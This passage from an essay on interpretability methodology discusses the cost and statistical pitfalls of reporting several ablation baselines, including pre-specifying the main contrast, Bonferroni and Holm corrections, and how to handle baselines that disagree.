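The most practical objection is that four baselines take about four times as many runs as one. This hardly matters for small models. Huang's whole analysis of GPT-2 small, including the controls, took less than four minutes without a graphics card. For large models, researchers could search for components with only the main baseline, then run the others on the few components they plan to make claims about. They would then miss components that matter only under another baseline, as Zhang and Nanda missed two of the three name movers, so the paper should state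 which baseline the search used.

Reporting more baselines also gives researchers more chances to find a flattering one. Naming the main contrast in advance is the best protection. Huang did something similar when the evidence that the five heads were specific to copying was weak, committing to a single larger rerun and reporting it even though the evidence had weakened further. The MambaVision researchers decided after a pilot, but before the main runs, to treat any effect within 0.10 points of zero as zero. They added a second margin later in response to reviewers and told readers to treat it as descriptive. Researchers who find a better baseline halfway through a project can likewise report it and label it as a later choice. Asiaee's intervals protect against stopping at a convenient moment, but not against choosing the contrast after seeing the results.

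Running many comparisons also produces false positives. Testing 144 heads with four baselines means 576 tests, and if no head had any effect, about 29 tests would still be significant at the 5 per cent level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With the fixed-sample formula above, correcting for 576 tests makes an interval only about 1.65 times as wide. The MambaVision researchers used a less strict version, the Holm procedure, which tests the smallest p-value against the full correction and relaxes it step by step for the others. Either method works only if researchers count every baseline they tried, including those they left out of the paper.

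Some researchers will object that it is too early for standards, or that authors will fill the new sections with stock phrases. Lan and colleagues reply that early guidelines can stay minimal and open to revision, and that sorting out a large, disorderly literature later would be harder. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real tests from perfunctory ones, though their own coders often disagreed about what counted as disclosure. A stated baseline is easier to check than stated assumptions because an auditor can compare it with the code.

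The hardest objection is that none of the proposals gives a rule for combining results when different baselines produce different effects. The four effects in the invented report average about 0.86, but that average is not the answer to any of the four questions. Pluralists can reply that when the questions differ there is nothing to combine, and a reader should use the row that matches the question. A benchmark can also set one baseline for everyone, as MIB does with its fixed counterfactuals.

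This reply does not help when two admissible baselines address the same question and give opposite answers. Suppose one set of corrupted prompts suggests that a head raises the lead by 0.5 and another suggests that it lowers it by 0.5. Asiaee's framework lets researchers declare a mixture of the two, but an equal mixture gives an effect of zero, and other mixtures make it positive or negative. Hitchcock raised the same objection about the medicine, whose effect seemed to depend on how many other patients took each dose. Researchers could instead report the range, or the worst case if they need a guarantee. Makou and colleagues reported their same-band advantage in Pythia under all three baselines, so readers can see that it was significant under only one, but readers still have to decide what to conclude about the model.
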